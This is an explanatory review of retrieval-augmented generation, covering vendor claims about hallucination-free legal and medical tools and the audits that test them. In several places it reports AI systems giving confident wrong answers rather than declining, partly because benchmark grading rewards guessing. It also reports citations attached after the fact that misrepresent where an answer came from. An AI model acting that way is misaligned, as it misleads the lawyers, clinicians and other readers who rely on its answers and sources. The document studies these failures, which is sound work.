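Any system can keep an exact record of the passages it puts into the generator's input, but it is harder to know whether the generator relied on them, as Lewis and colleagues found when they looked at a clue about Ernest Hemingway.

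RAG-Token retrieved five passages and wrote a clue that named two of Hemingway's novels. One passage mentioned *A Farewell to Arms* and another *The Sun Also Rises*. Each of these passages had a high probability when the model began writing the title mentioned in it, but the probabilities flattened out after the first word piece of each title. BART could complete the titles from its weights without relying on a particular passage. Lewis and colleagues write that the passages help guide the generation and draw out knowledge already in the weights.

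In this case the reader loses nothing, because both titles are correct and appear in the passages. But the model could use the same process to start from a name in a passage and add a detail that comes only from its weights, and the record of retrieved passages would look the same.

In some early experiments by Lewis and colleagues, on tasks such as writing stories, the retriever began to return the same passages whatever the input was. BART learned to ignore them, and the system performed no better than BART alone. The researchers suggest that stories may require less factual knowledge, or that long outputs give the retriever too little to learn from. A milder form of the problem appeared in question answering with MS MARCO, where the model learned to retrieve one particular set of passages for questions that were unlikely to benefit from retrieval. A list of sources under those answers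 would have correctly shown which passages were retrieved, but those passages would not have supported the answers.

Whether the passages contain the evidence depends on the retriever. Annotators had marked the Wikipedia articles that contain the evidence for the claims in FEVER. The top retrieved passage came from one of these articles for 71% of the claims, and at least one of the top ten did for 90%. These are good results, but a passage from the right article can still lack the decisive sentence.

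Even a careful reader can check an answer only against the sources the system shows. If the retriever returns a court decision but misses the later one that overruled it, the cited text will still support the answer. The abortion-law answer from Lexis+ AI was false even though the text it cited supported it.

### From "reduces" to "eliminates"

Lewis and colleagues claimed only that their models hallucinate less than BART, and other researchers have mostly used similar wording. Hagen and colleagues write that RAG has proven effective in grounding a model's statements, and so in "combatting" hallucination. Companies that sell RAG systems have sometimes claimed more, especially in law. In his 2023 report on the American judiciary, Chief Justice John Roberts named hallucination as a barrier to the use of AI.

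Some of their statements are just as modest. In Legal Current's *Generative AI Insights from Joel Hron*, the Thomson Reuters technology executive says the company uses RAG "to help reduce errors" and that "AI will never be 100% accurate". But when a customer asked whether its products would invent cases, as ChatGPT had for the New York lawyer, Hron answered "No". Thomson Reuters' later article *Beyond chatbots* claims that its legal assistant, CoCounsel, "dramatically reduces hallucination risk".

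Instructing a generator to answer only from retrieved passages makes it more likely to stick to them, but it can still misread them or add to them, and the passages may be the wrong ones. Casetext, the company that built CoCounsel, therefore claimed too much when it wrote that its engineers had "instructed" the product to answer from passages in its legal database or not at all, "leaving no opportunity for CoCounsel to hallucinate".

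LexisNexis released Lexis+ AI to all US customers in October 2023, according to LawNext's *LexisNexis Rolls Out Lexis+ AI for General Availability* (2023). In the headline of its announcement, the company promised "Hallucination-Free Linked Legal Citations", an absolute claim that covered only the linked citations. For everything else, it wrote that the product "minimizes the risk of invented content, or hallucinations".

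In *How Lexis+ AI Delivers Hallucination-Free Linked Legal Citations*, Wellen wrote that LexisNexis's promise was "not perfection", because no generative tool could be completely accurate, but that all linked citations were "100% hallucination-free". Another version of the article, *How Lexis+ AI Delivers Trustworthy Linked Legal Citations* (Wellen, 2024), calls them "verified and reliable" instead. By May 2025, LexisNexis (2025) was listing RAG among the ways the product "Reduces AI Hallucination Risk".

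Wellen also lists five checks that every question goes through. Four are meant to help the search find the right passage, by matching both words and meaning and then favouring recent, relevant and authoritative results. The fifth confirms that the cited cases are real. As Wellen describes them, none of the checks tests whether a real case supports the sentence that cites it.

Medical publishers make the same two kinds of claim. In September 2025, Wolters Kluwer announced UpToDate Expert AI, which answers questions from UpToDate, its reference work for doctors. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Wolters Kluwer jumps into the AI market*, the company holds that closing the product off from the wider web "eliminates the chance of hallucination", though that wording is the outlet's. Wolters Kluwer's own *A measured approach to evaluating AI at the point of care* is more careful. It says the product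 is designed to avoid responding when it can't find relevant UpToDate content, and adds a caveat about the generative technology.

The accuracy argument depends partly on the text in the corpus being correct. A closed, expertly edited corpus makes that more likely, but it doesn't by itself ensure that the retriever finds the right passage or that the generator follows it. Magesh and colleagues tested the legal products and concluded that the providers had overstated their claims.

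Companies promise traceability with fewer reservations. Thomson Reuters advertises "Every output traceable to verifiable sources". Its *Responsible AI in courts* connects this to RAG and explains that the citations let lawyers validate their results. Wolters Kluwer says of *UpToDate Expert AI* that "Every answer is traceable", with direct links to the topics in UpToDate. Such links and citations are valuable because they give readers something to check, but readers still have to do the checking themselves.

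Wolters Kluwer's *Generative AI and the future of clinical knowledge* makes the stronger claim that clinicians can see "how an answer was formed". A link to a source can't show that. Showing it would require evidence of which passages influenced which words, which RAG-Token's probabilities provided in a limited form.

### Guessing when the search fails

All these claims depend on what the generator does when the search finds nothing useful. Ideally, it would report this. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, accept that retrieval reduces hallucinations, but argue that the usual way of grading language models makes them less likely to do so.

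Under the usual grading, a guess with probability p of being correct earns p points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing, so guessing is the better strategy however small p is. This is true of any language model, including one with retrieval, because a failed search lowers p but "I don't know" still earns nothing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

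Accuracy on Natural Questions is 11.8% when no passage contains the answer. If each correct answer earns one point, answering 100 such questions earns 11.8 points, and leaving them all unanswered earns 0. If each wrong answer also lost a point, answering them all would earn 11.8 − 88.2 = −76.4, so it would be far better not to answer.

Kalai and colleagues therefore propose that tests state a confidence threshold t in their instructions and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If an answer has probability p of being correct, the average score for giving it is p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is positive only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses three points, so a model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure.

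A later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), tests a remedy that the usual grading discourages. Four leading models were given 4,326 short factual questions. Each model answered twice, compared its two answers, and abstained if they disagreed. This reduced errors for all four models, but it also reduced accuracy. Google's Gemini 3 Pro fell from 71% to 61% accuracy, but its average score rose from 0.43 to 0.52 when each wrong answer lost a point. Kalai and colleagues also don't expect web search to bring accuracy to 100%, because some answers can't be found, such as the birthday of a person who has never made it public.

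Their argument is about incentives, so it doesn't prove that every system with retrieval will guess. A company can tune its product to refuse, and Hron says in Legal Current that Thomson Reuters has to make its models do so when they lack the right information. But to refuse at the right moment, the system must detect that the search has failed. DPR gives little help with this, since it returns k passages for every question and is trained only to rank them. The generator has to determine from the passages that none contains the answer.

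An estimate of the generator's confidence could help, but Faegheh Hasibi of Radboud University reported at the 2025 seminar that current methods often fail to estimate reliably whether an answer is correct, even in simple systems that search once and then write. Hagen and colleagues report that participants brought open questions to the seminar, including how RAG systems can detect and express uncertainty.

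## Does retrieval reduce false answers in practice?

A system that can decline to answer may give a correct answer, a false answer or no answer, so retrieval can increase both accuracy and the number of false answers. Suppose a language model without retrieved passages answers 40 of 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and declines the other 40. With passages, it answers 60 correctly, gets 30 wrong and declines 10. Accuracy and the number of false answers have both risen by half.

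Early results, such as those in Shuster and colleagues' 2021 paper *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation*, were encouraging. Later studies have looked more closely at which answers improve, which get worse, and whether the search or the generator causes the errors.

### Answers that retrieval fixes or spoils

In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen and colleagues (2022) tested ten language models on about 14,000 questions. They built the questions from Wikidata, an open database of facts, using one template for each of 16 types of fact, such as a person's occupation or a film's director. They estimated how well known each subject was from the monthly views of its Wikipedia page.

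In the runs with retrieval, the model received only the top passage from the search. An answer counted as correct if it contained an accepted answer string. Everything else, including refusals, counted as wrong, so the study measures accuracy but does not count hallucinations separately.

A version of GPT-3, the strongest model in the test, answered about 34% of the questions correctly by itself and 41% with passages from Contriever, a dense retriever. The passages corrected its answers to 17% of the questions but led it to wrong answers on another 10% that it had answered correctly without them, for a net gain of 7 points.

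| GPT-3's answers | Share of questions | Top passage contained the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right with and without retrieval | 24% | 83% |
| Wrong alone, right with retrieval | 17% | 88% |
| Right alone, wrong with retrieval | 10% | 14% |
| Wrong with and without retrieval | 49% | 11% |

The top passage contained the answer for 42% of the questions. On those questions, GPT-3's accuracy rose from about 51% without the passage to 84% with it. On the rest, accuracy fell from about 22% to 10%, so GPT-3 got about half as many right with a passage that lacked the answer as it did from memory alone.

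The same figures separate retrieval errors from reading errors. With retrieval, GPT-3 got 59% of the questions wrong. The passage lacked the answer string in nearly nine out of ten of those cases and contained it in the rest. This split depends on the design, since a system that retrieves twenty passages will miss the answer less often but give the generator more irrelevant text.

Retrieval helped most with obscure subjects. On the 4,000 questions about the least-known subjects, a model with 20 billion weights scored 16% without passages and the larger GPT-3 scored 19%, so size made little difference. A model with only 2.7 billion weights did better than GPT-3 on these questions once it had Contriever's passages. For famous subjects, GPT-3 usually answered correctly without passages, and adding them helped little or lowered its accuracy.

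Mallen and colleagues therefore tried searching only when a subject's page views fell below a threshold, which they set separately for each type of fact. The best version combined Contriever's passages with background text that GPT-3 wrote itself. It reached 46.5%, 5.3 points above the best method that treated all questions alike.

These models are old, and newer ones recall many more facts without retrieval. Retrieval therefore has fewer wrong answers to correct and more right answers that a bad passage could change, although a newer model may also be better at ignoring such a passage. The questions were also generated from templates, and each asked for a single fact about a named subject. Real questions are more varied, and their popularity is harder to measure.

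### When a passage contradicts the model's memory

In *Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models*, Farahani and Johansson (2024) studied why one bad passage can change a model's correct answer. They used Atlas, a model trained together with a retriever, and kept only questions that it answered correctly both with and without a passage, so its weights must have held the answer. Then they replaced the correct answer in the passage with a false one of the same type, such as another city.

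Their examples for the question "What is the capital of Sweden?" show how small changes in a passage can affect the answer.

| Content of the passage | Atlas's answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Stockholm became Sweden's capital in 1634 | Stockholm | 0.84 |
| Milan became Sweden's capital in 1634 | Milan | 0.95 |
| Milan has been famous in Sweden since 1634 | Milan | 0.98 |
| Milan has been a capital since 1634, with no country named | Stockholm | 0.51 |
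| Milan became Italy's capital in 1634 | Stockholm | 0.64 |

Atlas copied the false answer from the second passage, as a system that relies on its sources should. The third passage is more worrying because it doesn't mention a capital. It names Sweden and a city, which was apparently enough for Atlas to answer "Milan" with near certainty. When the passage didn't mention Sweden or was about Italy, Atlas answered from memory.

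Farahani and Johansson conclude that Atlas relies more on the passage than on its memory when it can use either. They took measurements inside the network and describe two processes, one that determines whether the passage is relevant and one that copies from it if it is. If the first process treats an irrelevant passage as relevant, Atlas can therefore give a wrong answer even when its memory is correct. Such errors are likely because a retriever that misses the right passage tends to return another one about the same subject.

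A generator can't avoid this problem by always relying on its memory over the retrieved passages. Lewis and colleagues could update their system's answers about world leaders by replacing the index only because the generator used the new passages. A passage naming this year's president and a passage containing a mistake can both contradict the model's memory, so the contradiction alone doesn't show whether a passage is correct.

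General-purpose models can fail to follow relevant passages and can be misled by irrelevant ones. *Understanding Parametric Knowledge Injection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Tang, Ni and colleagues, 2025) rates ordinary RAG as "limited" in how faithfully it follows passages and "weak" in how well it withstands irrelevant ones. The paper studies an alternative that converts each passage into a small set of extra weights and adds them to the generator. The extra weights alone didn't consistently beat ordinary RAG on accuracy. Combining them with the passage text gave the best results overall, and the weights made the generator more likely to follow a passage that contradicted what it had learned in training.

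This makes the answer harder to check. Tang and colleagues point out that the extra weights lose some of the passage's details and are harder to interpret than text. The weights also take a lot of computation to train and a lot of space to store.

Tang and colleagues also found a flaw in earlier comparisons of the two methods. Those studies scored answers by F1, which measures word overlap with a reference answer and so penalises extra words. In one example, ordinary RAG scored 0.33 for a correct but detailed answer, while the alternative scored 1 for a short correct answer. Neither answer was false, so the gap in F1 did not reflect a difference in hallucination.

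### Passages that are relevant but not sufficient

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines passages as sufficient if they contain the information needed for a definite and plausible answer. For the question "What country does Ali live in?", the passage "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient, because it could mean Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient.

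The definition doesn't require the passage to be true, so a program can apply it without knowing the correct answer. Joren and colleagues had the language model Gemini 1.5 Pro apply it, and its judgements matched human labels on 93% of 115 deliberately difficult examples. Checking whether the passage contains the answer string, the method behind top-k accuracy, matched the human labels on 81%.

They then tested several models on three sets of questions. FreshQA contains questions about facts that change over time, while HotpotQA and Musique include many that require combining facts from different texts. Another language model sorted the responses into correct answers, refusals and hallucinations, which in this study means wrong answers. Although Musique comes with its own passages, the passages were insufficient for 55.4% of its questions.

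Passages improved accuracy overall, but they also made the models less likely to decline.

| Model | Declined without passages | Declined with passages |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |

Claude's figures are more informative than Gemini's, which are hard to interpret because a model that declines every question may be reacting to the wording of the prompt. When the passages were insufficient, the models tended to give wrong answers more often than they declined. Joren and colleagues suggest that having any passage may make a model more confident, so that it answers when it should decline.

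Refusing to answer whenever the passages are insufficient would discard many correct answers along with the false ones. The strongest models answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly even when the passages were insufficient. Some of these answers came from training, and a blind guess on a yes-or-no question has a 50% chance of being right. In other cases, the passages supplied one missing fact and the model's training supplied the rest. Readers can't fully check any of these answers against the passages.

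Joren and colleagues therefore predicted whether an answer would be wrong by combining the model's estimate of its confidence with a smaller model's classification of the passages as sufficient or insufficient. The system declined to answer when the predicted risk was too high. As a result, the share of correct answers among those it gave rose by 2% to 10%. A company could choose how cautious to make the system. The researchers also trained models on examples with "I don't know" as the answer, but these models still gave wrong answers more often than they declined.

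Better search would not have removed all the errors. Even when the passages contained enough information to answer, the models usually hallucinated more often than they declined. Some failed to combine facts from different passages or made arithmetic mistakes. In other cases the passage contradicted the reference answer, so the model may have read it correctly and still received no credit. Reading errors were more prominent here than in Mallen and colleagues' test, probably because many of the questions required several steps rather than one fact.

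### Better passages and more false answers

Mala, Gezici and Giannotti found in *Disentangling Faithfulness Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that better retrieval often doesn't reduce false answers from small models. They compared Contriever with a stronger search that merged the results of two retrievers and then reranked them. They prompted the models to answer strictly from the passages, and to say so if the passages didn't contain enough information.

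Mala and colleagues define a hallucinated answer as one that the passages don't support. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sorted the answers into three groups, and human annotators agreed with about 95% of the judgements they checked. The researchers didn't systematically test the models without passages, so their results show the effect of improving retrieval, not of adding it. The table gives the results for 1,200 questions from HotpotQA.

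| Model and search | Correct | Hallucinated | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion weights, Contriever | 0.3% | 0.4% | 99.3% |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion weights, stronger search | 9.1% | 30.8% | 60.1% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion weights, Contriever | 37.8% | 9.3% | 52.9% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion weights, stronger search | 49.3% | 16.0% | 34.8% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights, Contriever | 37.9% | 13.4% | 48.7% |
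| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights, stronger search | 46.3% | 16.7% | 37.0% |

All three models answered more questions with the stronger search, giving both more correct answers and more hallucinated ones. The share of answers that were correct barely changed for Llama, at about 74%, but fell from 80% to 75% for Qwen. Gemma went from declining almost every question to hallucinating more than three times as often as it answered correctly.

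Whether Qwen's change is an improvement depends on how heavily false answers are penalized. If a correct answer gains one point and a hallucinated one loses one, Qwen's score per 100 questions rises from 28 to 33 with the stronger search. If a hallucinated answer loses three points, as under the 75% confidence threshold that Kalai and colleagues propose, the score falls from about 10 to 1. Developers of a shopping assistant and developers of a medical reference could reasonably choose differently between the two systems.

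The effect also varied with the subject. On FinanceBench, a set of questions about company finances, the stronger search raised Qwen's accuracy from 18.5% to 30% but nearly doubled its hallucination rate, from 18.5% to 36%. On RAGTruth, its accuracy rose slightly and its hallucination rate fell from 8.5% to 7.5%.

The medical results were mixed as well. On PubMedQA, which asks about biomedical research, the stronger search raised Qwen's accuracy by only one point, to 61.8%, and the hallucination rate stayed at 35.7%. On CovidQA, accuracy rose from 9.5% to 15.3%, but the hallucination rate also rose, from 36.0% to 42.1%. These results come from a very small model tested on about 200 questions per set, and they are not error rates for the products that doctors use. They show that a generator may still make reading errors after the search improves.

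### The test of legal research tools

The most detailed test of commercial products comes from law. Magesh and colleagues wrote or collected 202 legal questions and registered them publicly before the test, so that they couldn't later choose the ones that made the products look bad. There were 80 general research questions, including some from bar exam preparation, and 70 whose answers depended on the time or the court. Another 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise.

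Researchers put the questions to three products with retrieval in spring 2024, and to GPT-4 without it. Legal experts graded every response by hand. Another grader, who didn't know the original grades, agreed with 85.4% of them on a sample of 48 responses. False statements and citations that didn't support the claim counted as hallucinations, while refusals and answers without citations counted as incomplete.

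| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | about 17% |

All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4, which Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* calls "a substantial improvement". But part of the improvement came from answering fewer questions. Ask Practical Law AI searches only articles by the company's own lawyers, and it gave incomplete responses to most of the questions. Nearly half of its complete answers were hallucinated, compared with 44% for Westlaw and 21% for Lexis+ AI. Magesh and colleagues found that when Westlaw and Ask Practical Law AI did answer, their answers weren't significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's.

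The comparison with GPT-4 doesn't isolate the effect of retrieval. Westlaw's product appeared to run on GPT-4, but the vendors disclosed little about their systems, which also differed in their prompts and checks. GPT-4's prompt included an instruction not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary", which probably made it decline to answer less often. A clean test would run the same generator with the same prompt, once with the retrieved passages and once without.

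The products listed the documents they had retrieved, so Magesh and colleagues could compare each hallucinated answer with its sources and look for the cause. A hallucination could have several causes, so the figures in a column can add up to more than 100%.

| Cause, as a share of hallucinated answers | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search missed the most relevant sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
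| Source didn't apply, for example because a court had overruled it | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Error of reasoning or reading | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Agreement with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Multiplying these shares by the hallucination rates gives the share of all responses in which each cause contributed to a hallucination. Poor search contributed in about 8% of responses from Lexis+ AI and 7% of those from Westlaw. Reading and reasoning errors contributed in about 5% for Lexis+ AI and 20% for Westlaw, so they account for most of the large gap between the two products. Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, which gave them more chances to include a false statement.

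Some of the search errors look like failures typical of similarity matching. When asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, Lexis+ AI used a source on "moral turpitude", a different legal concept with a similar name. Another question was whether the court should grant an airline's motion to dismiss in a case about a fatal plane crash. Ask Practical Law AI retrieved texts on such motions in bankruptcy and patent cases, although the issue was negligence. To find the right sources, the system would have had to identify the legal issue before searching.

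Magesh and colleagues also asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed. It answered with a real case, *Luther v. Locke*, that a different judge had decided. The researchers think the search matched the word "judge" and the plaintiff's name, William Luther, which lay close to the question in the vector space. A retriever that always returns the nearest passages will return some even for a fictional judge, and the generator then has to detect that the judge doesn't match.

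The tools made reading errors even when they had retrieved the right document. Westlaw's product stated that a court had recognised users' property rights in the online game *Second Life*, but the cited passage described an announcement by the company behind the game, not the court's decision. In another answer, it reported the opposite of what the Supreme Court had ruled on whether collateral counts as returned money. Ask Practical Law AI wrote that people under domestic-violence restraining orders could be barred from buying guns in the Fifth Circuit, a federal court region, but the article it cited reported that the region's appeals court had found the federal ban on possession unconstitutional.

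It isn't always clear whether the search or the generator caused an error. Lexis+ AI answered a question about deadlines under a bankruptcy rule with a case about deadlines in tax court. The generator may have ignored a warning in the text, or the excerpt it received may have left out the key information. The products list the documents they retrieve but don't show exactly which parts the generator received, so an outside tester can't tell which happened.

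The hallucination rates are also not estimates for everyday use, because Magesh and colleagues chose difficult questions to test some vendors' claim that retrieval had solved the problem. They found hallucinations in every category of question, so the problem wasn't confined to trick questions. Accuracy was highest on the questions with false premises, which Lexis+ AI and Westlaw often corrected.

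### Newer tools for legal research

LexisNexis released a new version of its tool soon after the test. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) warns against applying the 2024 figures to two later products, Lexis's Protégé (January 2025) and Westlaw's CoCounsel (August 2025). Both companies disputed the original findings. Thomson Reuters said its own tests had shown a lower hallucination rate, but LLRX quotes a legal blog's complaint that the vendors had not published their internal data.

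More recent tests suggest that legal AI has improved. LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports on a comparison by the testing company Vals AI, in which specialised legal systems and general language models both matched or exceeded lawyers' accuracy on legal research questions. These results are much better than the 20% to 65% in the 2024 test, though the questions and scoring differ. Accuracy also doesn't show how many of the remaining responses were false and how many were refusals, which a lawyer needs to know.

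Errors still reach the courts. On 3 April 2026, a federal appeals court ruled in *U.S. v. Farris* on a brief that a lawyer's office had prepared with CoCounsel, apparently after August 2025. According to LLRX, the brief cited real legal authorities but contained false quotations and misleading arguments. The court held that the lawyer should have checked them himself instead of leaving this to his staff. One case can't establish an error rate, but this one resembles many of the errors from 2024, in which a real source was cited but its contents were misreported.

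## Does a citation show where an answer came from?

The brief in *U.S. v. Farris* cited real legal authorities, so anyone who opened them could have found the false quotations. When a company calls an answer "traceable", it may mean any of five things about a cited passage:

1. The system retrieved the passage.
2. The answer cites it.
3. The passage supports the sentence that carries the citation.
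4. The generator relied on the passage when it wrote the sentence.
5. The sentence is true.

Suppose someone asks who played Sauron in the *Lord of the Rings* films, and the system retrieves a passage about the actor Sala Baker. Each of the first four statements can hold while the next one fails:

- The system retrieves the Baker passage, but the answer cites a passage about the trilogy's music.
- The answer cites the Baker passage, but the passage mentions only Baker's stunt work and not Sauron.
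- The passage says that Baker played Sauron, but the generator learned this in training and would have written the same sentence without it.
- The generator takes the name of the actor from the passage, but the passage names the wrong actor.

Some of these failures are much easier to detect than others. The system's log lists the passages it retrieved, though not the ones the search missed, and the citation is visible on the screen. A reader has to open the cited passage to check whether it supports the answer, and needs other sources as well to check whether the answer is true. It is hardest to check whether the generator relied on the passage, because the answer can look the same if it came from the generator's memory.

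In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) illustrate this with a question about the capital of Germany. One passage says that Berlin is the capital, and another says that Berlin has the best nightlife. A generator that answers from its training data might cite the nightlife passage, and a reader would notice the mistake. It might also cite the passage about the capital because that passage matches its answer. Its output would then be identical to that of a generator that had relied on the passage.

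Wallat and colleagues call support "citation correctness" and reliance "citation faithfulness". By their definition, a faithful citation must also be correct. The terms are easy to confuse because other researchers use "faithfulness" to mean support, as in "faithfulness hallucination".

Neither correctness nor faithfulness makes a sentence true, and a system will cite a false or planted document as readily as a sound one, as when one of Google's AI Overviews presented an April Fool's satire about "microscopic bees powering computers" as fact, an incident described in *New sources of inaccuracy?*

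### Measuring support

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, by Rashkin and colleagues, sets out the usual test for support, called attribution to identified sources. A passage supports a sentence if a reader would accept the sentence with the words "According to this passage" in front of it. The result doesn't depend on whether the sentence is true or on how the generator produced it.

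Two measures extend this test to whole answers. Citation precision is the share of citations that support their sentence. Citation recall is the share of factual sentences that their citations support. Suppose an answer has four factual sentences. The first has one supporting citation, the second has two, the third has one citation that doesn't support it, and the fourth has no citation. Three of the four citations support their sentence, so precision is 75%. Two of the four sentences are supported, so recall is 50%.

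High precision doesn't guarantee useful citations. In an example from Wallat and colleagues, a user asked how long Gabby was in a coma in *The Choice*. The answer had five citations, all attached to the word "novel" and the book's title, and none for "three months", the fact the user wanted.

In 2023, Liu, Zhang and Liang used both measures in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, an early audit of Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. Human judges found an average precision of 74.5% and an average recall of 51.5%, so about half the sentences lacked full support. Answers that seemed more fluent and useful tended to have worse citations. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because text copied closely from a web page is easy to support but often doesn't answer the question well.

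Checking by hand whether a cited passage supports an answer is slow, so most recent audits use a language model or a smaller classifier instead. This allows far larger samples, but the automated judgments are sometimes wrong.

### Audits of search assistants and medical answers

A citation audit's failure rate depends heavily on whether the auditors count whole responses or single sentences. Everything PR News' *The Citation Accuracy Crisis* describes a Stanford-led audit of 58,000 pairs, published in *Nature Communications* in April 2025. The sources failed to fully support between 50% and 90% of the language models' responses. These figures count whole responses, so one unsupported sentence is enough for a response to fail. If every response had ten sentences, each with an independent 90% chance of being supported, about 65% of responses would fail.

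In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters assessed news answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The study covered 2,709 responses, according to Search Engine Journal's *AI Assistants Show Significant Issues In 45% Of News Answers*. Sourcing was the biggest weakness, with citations often missing, misattributed or misleading. The 45% in the article's title includes other kinds of faults, so it isn't an error rate for citations.

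In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending queries over 40 days in March and April 2026 and collected 7,583 AI Overviews, the generated summaries that Google places above its search results. A language model split these into 98,020 claims and compared each one with the pages its Overview cited.

The cited pages supported 89.0% of the claims, though sometimes only in broader terms. Another 7.0% didn't appear in any cited text that Xu and colleagues could collect, 2.7% contradicted the cited pages, and for 1.4% the pages conflicted with one another. One Overview contradicted its source by saying that the Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, when the source said that the spacecraft would loop around it without entering orbit. Claims that cited more credible websites weren't much more likely to be supported.

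Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, found much weaker support when they asked Google medical questions in September 2026. The 3,474 Overviews they analysed contained 12,175 cited statements that they could check. A classifier found support for 47.1% of these statements, but a comparison with human judgements showed that it was too strict, and correcting for this raised the estimate to 56.7% (95% confidence interval 45% to 69%).

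In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The Overview's advice to keep the child awake did not appear on any of the cited pages.

Another 4,996 factual statements had no citation. If these count as unsupported, the share with support falls to about 40%. This measure is closer to citation recall.

Both audits studied the same product, but differences in their questions and methods may explain the gap between 89% and 57%. Half of Xu and colleagues' queries were about sports, while Agnoli and colleagues used medical questions that averaged 44 words and often required detailed advice. Xu and colleagues accepted support from any page cited in the Overview, whereas Agnoli and colleagues checked each statement against its own citations, as a reader does when following the link beside a sentence. The audits also used different judges, and some of the pages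 were unavailable to both.

Agnoli and colleagues also graded each Overview's medical quality against criteria that physicians had written for that question. Overviews with better-supported statements didn't score higher for accuracy and completeness, although support and score had a weak positive relationship for shorter questions. Overviews without citations scored about as well as the rest (40.4% against 39.2%).

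They offer three possible explanations but can't tell which is right. The web pages may be outdated or contradict medical consensus. Google's model may write mainly from what it learned in training. Or the system may write the answer first and then look for pages that agree with it. Errors in the automatic grading may also have made the relationship between support and accuracy look weaker than it is. Still, the result suggests that a high support rate is no substitute for checking medical accuracy.

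### Longer reports, weaker support

Research agents are language models that run many searches and then write a long report with citations. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models in this role. They checked whether each link worked, whether the page was on the right topic, and whether it supported the facts in the sentence that cited it.

For the leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of the pages were relevant. But the share of citations that passed the factual check ranged from 39% to 77%, and was only 24% for one open model. A reader who only glances at the linked page could easily miss this problem, because the page usually exists and is about the right subject.

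Onweller and colleagues then varied how many tool calls, such as searches, two of the models could make. The table shows the share of citations that passed the factual check.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The researchers suggest that the models mix up facts when they have to combine many sources. The scoring may also explain part of the decline. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the program applied it to all the uncited sentences before it, so more sentences would have failed if more searching led to longer stretches of text between citations. The judge was also a language model, and the researchers calibrated it by reviewing only 50 to 100 of its decisions.

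Other tests have produced very different figures. *DeepTRACE* (2025) reports citation accuracy between 40% and 80% for search engines and research agents. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites one benchmark with scores from 78% to 94%, and another on which the best system reached 65% for citation quality. The tasks and scoring rules differ too much for these numbers to show whether citations are improving.

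Some research agents divide the work among several models, which creates more opportunities for error. One model may take notes from web pages, and another may turn the notes into a report. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) sorts the faults by where they arise. The notes may not support a sentence in the report, they may support it without citing a source, or they may have good citations that the report drops in part or completely. In the last case, the evidence exists, but the reader can't trace the sentence to it.

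### Moving a citation with a few words

All these audits measure whether a cited page supports a sentence, but a page can support a sentence that the generator wrote from memory. Wallat and colleagues tested whether a model relied on the passages it cited by changing the retrieved passages and checking whether the citations changed. They used Command R+, a model with 104 billion weights that Cohere trained to write answers with citations, and gave it five Wikipedia passages for each question from Natural Questions.

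Command R+ attaches its citations to short phrases, usually two to four word pieces long. Wallat and colleagues took a cited phrase, such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to the end of a different passage, without any factual context. They kept the originally cited passage in the input, ran the model again, and counted how often it cited the altered passage for the same phrase.

They call this behaviour post-rationalization because they assume that the model produces an answer first and then finds matching words to cite. The rate was 12% when the phrase was added to a random passage, 55% when it was added to a passage that the model had already cited for something else, and 57% when it was added to one that the model had judged relevant but hadn't cited. These rates exclude cases where the new answer didn't repeat the phrase, which made up 30% to 37% of the total.

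Wallat and colleagues summarise their result as a lack of faithfulness in "up to 57% of the citations". The 57% comes from inputs that the researchers had altered to attract a wrong citation, and only from the type of passage that attracted the most, so it doesn't show how often citations are unfaithful in ordinary answers. A citation that stays in place may also be unfaithful, since the model may have matched words in the original passage too. The experiment therefore shows only that matching words can lead a model to cite a passage.

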